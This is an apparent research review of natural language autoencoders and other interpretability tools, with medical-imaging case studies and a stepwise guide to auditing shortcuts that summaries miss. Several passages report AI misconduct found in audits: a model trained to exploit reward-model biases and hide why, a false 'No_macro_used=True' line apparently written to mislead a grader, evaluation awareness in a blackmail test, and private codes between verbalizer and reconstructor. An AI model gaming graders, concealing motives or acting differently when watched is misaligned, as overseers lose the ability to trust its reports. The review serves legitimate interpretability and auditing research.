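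Squared error gives some reason to expect confident guesses. Suppose an activation contains a detail, such as the name of a king, as a direction with squared length v, and the verbalizer names the right king with probability p. The reconstructor adds the direction for the named king at a fraction s of full strength. If the directions for different kings are at right angles, the average error from this detail is

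v(1 − 2ps + s²)

which is smallest at s = p, where it equals v(1 − p²). Leaving the king out costs v. A name that is right only one time in four therefore still reduces this error by about 6%, and naming someone always beats naming nobody unless the space is needed for something else. The reconstructor can also learn to discount the guess by itself, so there is no reward for adding "perhaps".

A false name can also help by indicating the topic, since naming any king of the right dynasty shows that the text is about Korean history. The results fit this when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. Both differences were noisy, so the test is only a weak check on any single claim.

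### Gist and specifics

A typical explanation from the Qwen2.5-7B NLA has three paragraphs, but reconstruction depends mostly on the last, which describes the final token. Removing that paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two hardly affects it. An NLA whose warm start used only the last paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for the full version. Yet an auditor who wants to know how the model interprets the whole text will probably care more about the first two paragraphs.

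Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested a released NLA for the same model by altering its explanations and measuring how well the reconstructor could recover the activation. A score of 0 equals the average match with an unrelated activation, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase it | 0.75 |
| Hide words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
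| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Hide the words that carry content | 0.04 |

The reconstruction evidently depends on what the words mean, but it depends mostly on their general meaning. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from the explanations, replaced each with a false alternative and ran the reconstructor again. The score dropped by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of the claims. With a threshold of 0.02 the figure was 4.2%, and with 0.10 it was 1.6%.

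This test measures whether the reconstruction depends on a claim, not whether the claim is true or whether the explanation leaves anything out. A true claim can make no difference to the reconstruction. The 2% is also a lower bound, because in a control with a topic that the activation was known to encode, the method detected the topic only 28% of the time. Dividing 2.1% by 0.28 gives about 7.5%, though the same correction may not apply to ordinary claims. Careless editing would have raised the figure. One language model that Dingeto tried as an editor often rewrote more than the claim itself, which inflated the result about sevenfold.

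Many of the missing specifics don't seem to be in the activation, so the verbalizer is only partly responsible for leaving them out. A probe on a single activation scored about 6% on specific facts and 18% on gist, where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Averaging activations over many positions raised the gist score to about 50%. Dingeto also used the model's own final scoring step to look in later layers for the correct values of 316 false claims, each of which was a single token. The correct token was among the top 50 in 0.6% of cases at the layer the NLA reads and in 10.1% at the last layer tested. An explanation of one activation can't be expected to contain facts that the model has stored at other positions or hasn't yet put together.

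Researchers can separate the two causes by using artificial data. Dingeto trained small models on stories made from templates, so that every fact in a story was known. In one set of stories, the explanations lost information that the activation contained. Probes could read some facts from the activation with 55% to 72% accuracy, but the explanations stated those facts correctly only 15% to 26% of the time.

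In all five runs with ordinary training, the verbalizer and the reconstructor also developed a private code in which false words carried information. For example, one story put a girl called Mia in a forest with a compass, but the explanation put her at a market with a mirror. Changing "market" or "mirror" to another word made the reconstruction worse, so the reconstructor was relying on those false words. When Dingeto used a reconstructor trained separately from the verbalizer, the share of coded words that mattered to the reconstruction fell from between 53% and 89% to between 8% and 23%, while true claims continued to matter. A false statement in such a code hides an omission, because the information reaches the reconstructor but not a person reading the text.

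NLAs for real models show little sign of private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and each change lowered the FVE only slightly. The paraphrase and synonym results in the table agree with this. Template stories have a small fixed vocabulary, which may make a code easier to develop.

Training the model itself to keep chosen words easy for a probe to read made explanations much more accurate about those words. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the share of stated words that occurred in the text rose from 6% to about 45%. A probe that found the same share of the words as the explanations did was still more accurate, with about 80% of the words it reported occurring in the text.

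### Longer training and wider windows

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that more training helps an NLA's explanations keep some kinds of useful content but not others. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds and tested them along the way, averaging the scores over twelve runs. All the scores rose sharply in the first 100 rounds and then diverged.

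| What the explanation should reveal | After the first 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| A secret word that the model has learned to hide | Mostly kept improving |
| A concept the researchers added to the activations | Mostly kept improving |
| The age of a blog's author | Stayed about the same |
| The period in which a book was written | Declined |
| The technique behind an answer to a mathematics problem | Declined |

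The last two declined even though the reconstruction was still improving. All five tests measure omission by checking whether the explanation contains a particular piece of information. In the mathematics test, Qwen had to answer without writing out any working, and a judge checked whether the explanation named a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formulas. The model may not have used that technique, so this score could also fall because the explanations contain fewer good guesses.

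Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activation contains such information, but that it adds little to reconstruction, so training replaces it with information that adds more. An SAE neglects a signal with small variance for the same reason. They explain the other scores differently. The activations may contain little information about an author's age, and the verbalizer may only need more training at reporting secret words.

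What an explanation can contain also depends on the choice of layer and position. For six of the models with secret words, an NLA trained on layer 24 revealed the word more reliably when the researchers gave it activations from an earlier layer. Choosing positions matters because writing hundreds of tokens about every token of a long conversation takes a lot of compute. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) generated 4.7 million explanations, covering every position in conversations that contained a planted instruction, a lie or a secret. In three of their four datasets, only 1.3% to 30% of the explanations mentioned what an auditor would be looking for. An auditor who reads the explanations at a few arbitrary positions may therefore miss it.

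One way to save money is to average the activations over a window of w positions and explain the average. A signal that occurs at only one position then has 1/w of its original strength. Unrelated content that varies from position to position partly cancels out and shrinks to roughly 1/√w. With a window of 16, the brief signal falls to a sixteenth and the unrelated content to about a quarter, so the signal is about four times harder to pick out. A signal that lasts through the whole window keeps its full strength, so it becomes about four times easier to pick out.

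Bazzani and Mossing observed both effects. The secret word appeared mostly in explanations for the start of the model's reply, and averaging made it steadily harder to recover. They also gave Qwen clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it made up a result without admitting it. Explanations from all parts of the made-up passage were about equally likely to mention the fabrication, so widening the window helped until it extended beyond the passage, and then hurt. Training the NLA on averaged activations recovered some of the secret words lost at wide windows. Summaries do drop brief signals in this case, but the loss comes from averaging, before any words are written.

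### What the explanations recover

NLA explanations can contain information that the model can't state when asked. After removing documents that gave the answer away, Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the document. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the documents alone, so the clues were in the text, but Qwen couldn't use them to answer. Part of the advantage may come from the warm start, in which the verbalizer learns to describe texts by training on a stronger model's summaries.

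Researchers can also change what a model does by editing an explanation. Given a couplet's first line ending in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit in this explanation with a mouse and changed the related words to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" instead.

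The difference might only have promoted the word "mouse", so the researchers tried a case where the edit didn't contain the answer. The user asked for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd numbers much more common. This shows that the activation influences the choice, as swaps with the Jacobian lens do, but not that the explanation described the activation correctly. Šekrst and Geld point out that the added difference may work like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised, whatever the model represented before. The set-up was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the model's original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

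The most practical evidence comes from automated audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned about an invented Oxford study listing 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why. Software agents then had to find the root cause: the model knew it was exploiting such biases. Agents with an NLA could do this without the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. SAEs didn't reliably help; they had latents for single habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the general idea of a biased reward model.

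The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of habits that the agents found. It mainly helped them connect a habit they had already noticed to the reason for it. It worked only when it read the right layer, since explanations from NLAs that read a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. NLA explanations have also been useful in real investigations, including one into why a model replied to English prompts in Russian.

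Better training can reduce the false statements. Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from many layers and a weighted mixture of activations from earlier positions. For the last 50 rounds, they also had a judge reward true claims and penalise false ones. The new version did better than the old one on most of their tests, and its claims about the text were substantially more accurate.

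Using the judge throughout training, however, made the explanations vague. One text was about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA attributed the event to Berkeley and Loyola. The NLA trained with the judge throughout described only a "likely university setting", which avoids the false statement but omits the university's name.

### Activations or text

Researchers disagree about whether verbalizers reveal anything about a model's internal workings or only restate the text it has read. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two methods older than NLAs. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a prompt for a language model with no special training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about a whole layer of activations. The usual test questions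 are about facts such as the currency of a country named in the text.

Li and colleagues put the same questions to an ordinary copy of the model, which was given the text but no activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ordinary copy averaged 64% accuracy, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes scored 38%. For Ministral 8B, the ordinary copy did best, with 68% against 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes. In another test, they trained a model to recover the text from the activations and answered the questions from the recovered text. This worked about as well as LIT on most of the questions. LIT receives only activations, so its answers must use some information from them, but in these tests that information could be just the input text.

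To find out whether the answers came from the model under study or from the verbalizer, they taught the model facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods. When the foods and other attributes were also invented, neither method got any answers right. They then reversed the test, using a verbalizer that had learned about the people and a model that had not. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, but LIT was right 12% to 45% of the time and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses may account for some of these scores. Still, the results are good evidence that a verbalizer's description of a model can include facts that only the verbalizer has learned.

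This objection applies to the audit with the invented study. The NLA's training texts didn't include the study, but its verbalizer began as a copy of the model that had learned about it. The phrase "known reward model biases" could therefore have come from the verbalizer's memory instead of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the NLA's starting weights contained this knowledge, and they interpret the result as drawing out what the model knew. Either source may be good enough for an auditor who wants to discover a hidden motive, but the difference matters more if the question is what the model was representing at a particular moment.

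Torrielli and colleagues give the best reply to the objection. They took copies of a model, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it, and gave every copy the same prompts, which contained none of the three words. The verbalizer had been trained only on the original model, so it couldn't have learned the secret words in training. Its explanations contained a copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. The text was identical, so the difference must have come from the activations.

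In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used activations that don't correspond to any text. They made them by adding and subtracting the activations for single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". Across four open models, the explanations included the expected word, here "queen", 80% to 87% of the time, and almost never included the subtracted word. Guessing from the third word, here "woman", doesn't account for the result, because the combination still led to the expected word 77% to 82% of the time in cases where the third word's activation alone never did.

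NLAs do read activations, but much of what they need for reconstruction is available from the nearby text. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor to use only the last 12 tokens of the text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that reads the activations at 12 positions reached about 0.8. This NLA copied an average of 11 consecutive tokens word for word from the text, compared with about 3 for the ordinary version. Raw text did much worse in Dingeto's test, scoring 0.27 where the explanation scored 0.84, but that reconstructor had learned from explanations and not from raw text, which put the text at a disadvantage.

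### Identifying without describing

A verbalizer's explanation may not describe an activation well, even if the activation can be reconstructed from it. A library's shelfmark lets someone with the catalogue find the right book every time, but it doesn't describe the book's contents. Šekrst and Geld argue that successful reconstruction likewise shows that the words contain enough information to recover the activation, but not that they accurately describe what the activation does.

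Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a released NLA by using its own reconstructor to choose between explanations of an activation. The reconstructor turned each candidate explanation into an activation, and the test chose the explanation whose activation was closest to the original. This method chose the right explanation in all 320 comparisons with explanations of activations from other conversations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with explanations that differed from the right one by one false claim. The standard error is 6.7 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 73%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing.

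These rivals were false about the conversation itself, which anyone can check by reading it. Claims about what the model believes or intends are harder to check, and Denamganaï didn't test any. The experiment tested whether the reconstruction score can reveal a false statement, not how many false statements the NLA makes. A private code is unlikely to explain the poor result, because rewording an explanation without changing its meaning moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way toward another activation's reconstruction.

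This distinction can matter a great deal when researchers study whether models suspect a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for mentions of testing in explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations. Such mentions appeared in 4% of ordinary coding sessions and in more than 5% of the transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model's output never mentioned a test. The rate also tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and to rise when they added a direction associated with being tested. Something in the activations therefore follows the difference between tests and ordinary use. But Šekrst and Geld note that a representation of artificial-sounding prompts or of a benchmark's format would respond the same way, and a model could represent either without believing it is being tested.

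Bazzani and Mossing come closest to asking whether explanations in words reveal a shortcut. They gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct option, followed by one with the square next to a wrong option. When the model chose the marked option, they asked again without the square to find out whether it had followed the square or would have made the same mistake anyway. For 438 cases of each kind, a judge then read the explanation of the activation at the last square and estimated whether the square had influenced the answer.

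Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of the changes to the recipe helped much. Perhaps the activation at the square contains little about what the model would have done without the square. In an earlier test with similar questions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked only whether the explanations correctly reported that the square marked the right answers, and NLAs improved at this with training. An explanation can therefore mention a spurious feature but leave out whether the model relies on it.

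## Case reports from medical imaging and from audits of language models

When researchers plant a shortcut in a model, they can check explanations against it. With an ordinary model, they have to infer what it relies on from its mistakes, its explanations and its training data. Some of the best-documented attempts come from medical imaging, where images from another hospital provide a ready-made test. Others come from the audits that Anthropic carries out before releasing a language model.

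### COVID-19 in the corner of the picture

In 2020, researchers built thousands of AI systems to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington doubted the impressive results. If every positive X-ray comes from one collection and every negative one from another, a network can succeed by recognising the collection instead of the disease. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes their audit. Published papers usually explained how to make a network but didn't provide the network itself, so the team built a typical one and tested hundreds of variations of it.

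The networks did well on images they had not seen from the collections they had trained on. Their accuracy fell by half on images from elsewhere, according to the university's computer science school (Allen School, 2021). The team also trained networks on images from a single region, which seemed less likely to contain a misleading cue, but these networks did worse on outside images too.

The drop revealed a problem but not its cause. Heat maps then highlighted the corners of the image, the patient's diaphragm and the markers that label the left or right side of an X-ray. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as a doctor would hope. Janizek warned that such a system can seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only when many are examined.

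A heat map can mark a tag even when the network ignores it, as the planted hospital tags showed, but the team also tested the classifiers on altered images. They used generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa, and the results typically fooled the classifiers. Swapping the written text between a positive and a negative X-ray confirmed that the classifiers depended on the text. DeGrave thinks doctors rarely or never used these systems for diagnosis, although at least one had reached several hospitals, perhaps only for research.

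### What a drop at another hospital means

The usual score in this field is the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), a network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those systems and 0.815 on images from a third. Ranking patients from the first two systems only by their hospital system's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861.

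A little algebra shows how a hospital's name can score so well. Suppose a fraction a of the pneumonia patients, and a fraction b of the other patients, come from the system with more pneumonia. Counting ties as half,

AUC = ½ + (a − b)/2

so an AUC of 0.861 means that a and b differ by about 0.72. They could be 90% and 18%, for example.

The network's AUC was only 0.805 within one of the original systems and 0.733 within the other, so it probably wasn't much worse at recognising pneumonia when tested at the third. Comparisons between patients from different systems had inflated the AUC of 0.931, and a test at a single system doesn't include any.

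A network's performance can drop at a new hospital even if it uses no shortcut, because patients and equipment differ between hospitals. *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.925 on internal test data and 0.839 and 0.798 on two outside collections, with heat maps that highlighted lung lesions. The network also identified 17 of 38 COVID-19 patients whose X-rays were originally reported as normal, while none of the study's seven radiologists identified more than two. The network may have detected traces of disease too faint for people to see. But if the positive and negative X-rays came from different machines or settings, it could have got the same result by recognising those differences, and a heat map over the lungs wouldn't rule this out.

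Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that contrast and sharpness can act as shortcuts for detecting COVID-19. Both affect the whole picture, including the lungs. To find them, the researchers trained "detective" networks that should respond to one of these properties and not to the disease. Each detective had to pass two tests. In the published version, detectives for one shortcut scored between 0.49 and 0.56 on a set of COVID-19 X-rays, close to guessing, but separated the two classes perfectly after the researchers added the shortcut. If a certified detective can separate the classes in another collection, that collection probably contains the shortcut. The researchers ran their detectives on five collections. This method examines the data, so one still has to check whether a given classifier uses the shortcut.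 Someone also has to think of a possible shortcut, such as sharpness, before training a detective for it.

Simple counting can also reveal potential shortcuts. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (2026) compares about 112,000 X-rays from a widely used public collection by whether the beam entered the patient from the front or the back. X-rays taken from the front had more than three times the odds of being labeled with consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung. Differences in age and sex didn't explain this. Hospitals often take X-rays from the front when a patient is too ill to stand, so the beam's direction may be real evidence of illness as well as a potential shortcut. The study didn't test whether any network uses it.

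### Race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, a task that radiologists widely believed was almost impossible. On chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of the training images, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98.

The obvious explanations didn't account for the networks' ability to predict race from medical images. Predicting race from body-mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, and predicting it from the patient's diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, diagnoses and body-mass index together reached only 0.65. Networks still scored about 0.95 after the researchers clipped the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density. However, a network trained on data with equal disease distributions scored only 0.75. This suggests a larger role for disease,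 though balancing the data may also have left fewer images to learn from.

The researchers then filtered the images. One filter removed fine detail and left only broad areas of light and dark, and the networks did well until the images were badly degraded. The opposite filter left only fine detail. Networks trained on these images did well even when the radiologists on the team couldn't tell that the images were X-rays.

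Heat maps didn't help find the signal, because no region consistently stood out. Covering the regions the heat maps marked lowered the AUC, but it stayed at 0.67 or above. In an earlier version of the paper, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the researchers divided each X-ray into nine squares. Blanking out any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. Using only one square gave an AUC between 0.60 and 0.88, with the best results from the top row.

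The signal therefore seems to be repeated across the picture. If several squares each contain nearly all of it, deleting any one of them makes almost no difference, so a test that deletes one part at a time will make every part look unimportant. A heat map can only show that the signal is more or less everywhere.

The signal for race was easier to locate in heart scans. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) studies networks that trace the outline of the heart in magnetic resonance images and work less well for some racial groups. Race was again easy to predict from the images, but the heat maps highlighted areas outside the heart, namely fat under the skin and image artefacts. To check this, the researchers removed the heart from the images, and the accuracy of race prediction stayed high. When they instead cropped the images tightly around the heart, accuracy fell.

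### Present or used

Being able to train a network to predict race doesn't show that a disease classifier uses race as a shortcut. Banerjee and colleagues came closer by freezing a network trained to detect disease and training only a new final layer to predict race. The AUC was between 0.80 and 0.86, so the network had kept information about race without being trained to. However, Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that their study found no new differences in how well AI works for different groups.

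Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, argue that disease classifiers use information about a patient's demographic group. They trained 3,456 networks on one large collection of chest X-rays. The more easily a patient's group could be predicted from a network's activations, the more its error rates tended to differ between groups. For networks that detect fluid around the lungs, the correlation for race was 0.71. This correlation could arise even if the networks didn't use group information, for instance if some training settings make groups easier to predict and also widen the gaps in error rates. Better evidence is that training methods designed to remove this information could close the gaps with little loss of accuracy. The improvement didn't reliably carry over to other hospitals. For 5 of 16 combinations of disease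 and patient group, the networks that were fairer on the original X-rays tended to be less fair on those from elsewhere.

A newer study suggests the opposite. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect ten findings, such as an enlarged heart, from the activations of large pretrained image networks, which they left unchanged. They then subtracted the part of the activations that a linear regression could predict from a patient characteristic, retrained the classifiers and measured the drop in performance.

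| Characteristic | AUC for predicting it from the activations | Average loss of AUC after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest of these characteristics to predict but mattered least. A characteristic mattered more when it was more strongly associated with the finding in the hospital's own patients. Removing race also barely changed the difference in AUC between racial groups, which fell from 0.071 to 0.070. Kim and colleagues think this difference mostly reflects how common the findings are in each group and how they look.

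These results don't rule out a shortcut. The researchers retrained the classifiers after each removal, so the small loss shows only that a classifier can do without race. The original classifier may still have used it. The removal was also incomplete, because a small neural network could still predict race from what was left with an AUC of 0.91. And Yang and colleagues trained whole networks for each disease, which gives a network more opportunity to learn a shortcut than training a simple classifier on fixed activations does. Recent networks clearly still encode race, but how much they rely on it probably depends on their training.

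### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, saved partway through training, sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian, Arabic or Spanish. The problem was visible in the outputs, but the reason for it wasn't obvious. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated it with an NLA, which describes a model's activations in words.

In one conversation, the user's message mentioned vodka, and the model answered in Russian. The word "vodka" doesn't seem to have caused the switch, because the NLA explanations referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed it to "champagne". They then searched the explanations for five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the explanations mentioned the language of the coming reply well before the model began writing in it.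 Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbalizer wasn't just adding languages at random.

The explanations suggested that the model persistently treated the user's first language as "really" Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They later found such examples. This correct prediction about the training data is good support for the explanation, though retraining the model without those examples would be a stricter test.

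With such data, the best way to predict the language of the reply is to look for faint signs that the prompt is a translation or that its writer isn't a native speaker. The model seems to have learned to do this, which is a shortcut in the sense used here. A person reading the prompt would hardly notice these signs, but the explanations persistently mentioned the inferred language, so the cue was evidently strong enough in the activations for a summary to capture.

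### A false flag and a missed remark

Another case comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's safety report on that model. During training, the model had to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The NLA explanations described this line as a way to mislead a grader. The model did not mention a grader in its written output.

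If this is right, the model had learned to seek the grader's approval instead of following the instruction. A careful reviewer could have caught the false line by reading the script. The NLA added only the motive, which is hard to check. Bazzani and Mossing mention similar findings from the training of Claude Opus 4.8, where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned.

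NLAs can also miss a spurious cue. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. A model that behaves well only because the scenario looks like a test is relying on a spurious cue. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA explanations indicated this suspicion less often than the model's own words did.

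Sampling was part of the problem, because the researchers read explanations for only 50 random tokens in a response of several thousand. If the model's remark that it suspected a test took up 1% of the response, 50 random tokens would miss it completely with probability 0.99^50, or about 60%. But the explanations for tokens right next to the remark didn't mention a test either, so reading more tokens might not have been enough. The researchers could recognise this failure only because the model had written its suspicion down.

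### Who found the cue

| Case | First sign of trouble | What pointed to the cue | What the summary contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | Poor results on outside images | Heat maps, altered images and swapped text | Some heat maps showed the markers, others the lungs |
| Race in chest X-rays | Earlier reports of unequal accuracy | Nobody has identified it | Heat maps showed no consistent region |
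| Race in heart scans | Unequal accuracy between groups | Heat maps, then images without the heart | Heat maps pointed to fat and artefacts |
| Replies in Russian | The replies themselves | NLA explanations, then training data | Explanations named the inferred language |
| False line about macros | NLA explanations during an audit | NLA explanations and the script | Explanations described a motive |

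In most of these cases, bad results or strange replies first alerted people to a problem, and a summary then helped to narrow down the cause. Only the macro case began with a summary. Inspecting the data was most useful once the investigators had a specific idea of what to look for, although in the comparison of X-ray beams, counting came first.

The methods also depend on luck in different ways. Testing a model at another hospital won't reveal a shortcut that works equally well there, and race was predictable at every hospital where Gichoya and colleagues tried it. The language switches were easy to notice because almost anyone can tell Russian from English. If the same faulty data had only made the model's advice slightly worse for people it classified as foreign, researchers might have had no reason to investigate.

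### What a collection of cases can't show

One well-documented case proves that a kind of failure happens and can show later investigators what to look for. Case reports can't establish how common the failure is, because investigators miss some shortcuts and seldom write up the models in which they find none.

This matters especially for the claim that shortcuts are concentrated in the part that summaries omit. Suppose a group of models has 100 shortcuts, 50 in the explained part and 50 in the omitted part. If investigators find and report 20 of the first 50 but only 2 of the others, over 90% of the published cases will involve something a summary captured, even though the true split is even. Publication can also bias the count in the opposite direction, because a shortcut that the usual explanation missed makes a more interesting paper. Counting published cases can't separate these effects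 from a real difference in where shortcuts occur.

Accounts of success with these tools need the same caution. Anthropic reports that in automated audits of a model trained to exploit an invented list of biases, agents without access to the training data found the root cause in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA and in less than 3% without one. That is a large improvement, but the agents with an NLA still failed about six or seven times for every success, and a detailed description of one successful run would leave those failures out.

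Studies that test a whole list and report every result avoid part of this problem. Kim and colleagues tested 24 patient characteristics for ten findings and six networks, a total of 1,440 combinations, and reported the many that made almost no difference. But they could test only characteristics that the hospital had recorded about its patients, so they left out cues such as image sharpness or a marker in the corner.

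## How to audit the unexplained part

Auditors who use an SAE or a similar summary want to know whether a model relies on a shortcut that the summary leaves out, and how much to trust the result if they find none. They must first write down what the model is meant to do and which cues it is allowed to use, because the same cue, such as an image's background, can be a shortcut in one task and good evidence in another. The audit then has six steps.

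### Step 1: Measure the residual group by group

Auditors need a measure of the activations, such as the FVE, and a measure of behaviour, such as the KL divergence after a substitution. Both can be good on average but bad for particular inputs. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE for one layer of the language model Qwen2.5-7B on educational web pages. Its FVE was 0.72 on general text, 0.57 on chemistry, 0.46 on Russian and 0.35 on Japanese. If 2% of a test set were Japanese and the rest general text, the average FVE would still be about 0.71.

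The obvious groups to compare are those that already have labels, such as language, hospital, camera, or whether the model's answer was right. Sorting inputs by residual size and reading the worst 1% may reveal groups that nobody had labeled.

The FVE of a group depends on whether one measures variance around the group's own mean or around the mean of all inputs. Suppose the average squared error for Japanese text is 0.3, the variance within Japanese text is 0.5, and the squared distance between the Japanese mean and the overall mean is 1. The FVE is then 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4 by the first method and 1 − 0.3/1.5 = 0.8 by the second. The second figure mostly reflects the SAE's ability to detect that the text is Japanese.

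Losses are also hard to compare between groups. In the same study, the loss with the SAE in place was 0.94 on chemistry and 2.39 on general text, even though the SAE reconstructed chemistry less well. The chemistry texts are presumably easier to predict, so auditors should subtract the model's loss without the SAE on the same text. With a hundred small groups, a few will look bad by chance, so auditors should check the worst ones on new data.

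### Step 2: Compare with controls

The usual way to test how the residual affects behaviour is to compare it with a random error of the same size. In GPT-2 small, the random error does less damage than the SAE's error. But Engels and colleagues cite later work in which this gap disappeared when the random error pointed along the difference between two real activations. This fits the suspicion that ordinary random errors fall mostly in directions that have little effect on the model's output. Running both controls takes little extra work and shows whether the result depends on the kind of random error.

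Labels need a different control, an SAE whose encoder or decoder is restricted during training. Korznikov and colleagues trained three of these for Gemma 2 2B, alongside ordinary SAEs. The "frozen decoder" version fixes the directions that the latents add to the reconstruction at their random starting values. The "frozen encoder" version keeps the patterns that activate the latents random. In the "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions can move, but their cosine similarity with the random start must stay at or above 0.8.

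For 200 latents of each SAE, the paper measures how well the label predicts which of 100 texts activate the latent, where guessing would score 0.5. The ordinary SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.87 (the paper also gives 0.88). The table gives results for three other measures.

| | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVE | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
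| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

These results are a serious warning, but they are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary compares the ordinary SAE with whichever control did best on each measure, and no single control matched it on all of them. The soft-frozen SAE could also learn when each latent should be active, which the label score depends on. Training could change its directions considerably too. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. With a frozen encoder, where the activation patterns really are random, only about 30% of the latents had a label score above 0.7.

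Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three controls with the same data and settings as the SAE under test, repeating the runs where possible, and reporting the gap for each measure separately. Auditors can also run their whole search for shortcuts on the controls. If they find as many "shortcuts" among latents with random activation patterns as in the real SAE, most of those in the real SAE are probably noise.

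### Step 3: Probe for named suspects

If auditors already suspect a specific concept, such as a hospital tag or the writer's gender, they should start with a probe. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts nobody has thought of, and that simpler methods often do better when the concept is known. They cite a test on 500 concepts in which four simpler methods, including an ordinary probe and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than an SAE.

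An auditor can train the same kind of probe on the activation, the reconstruction and the residual. If a probe does well on the activation but much worse on the reconstruction, the reconstruction has lost information. Good performance on the residual is harder to interpret, because the residual also contains leftovers from features the SAE captured.

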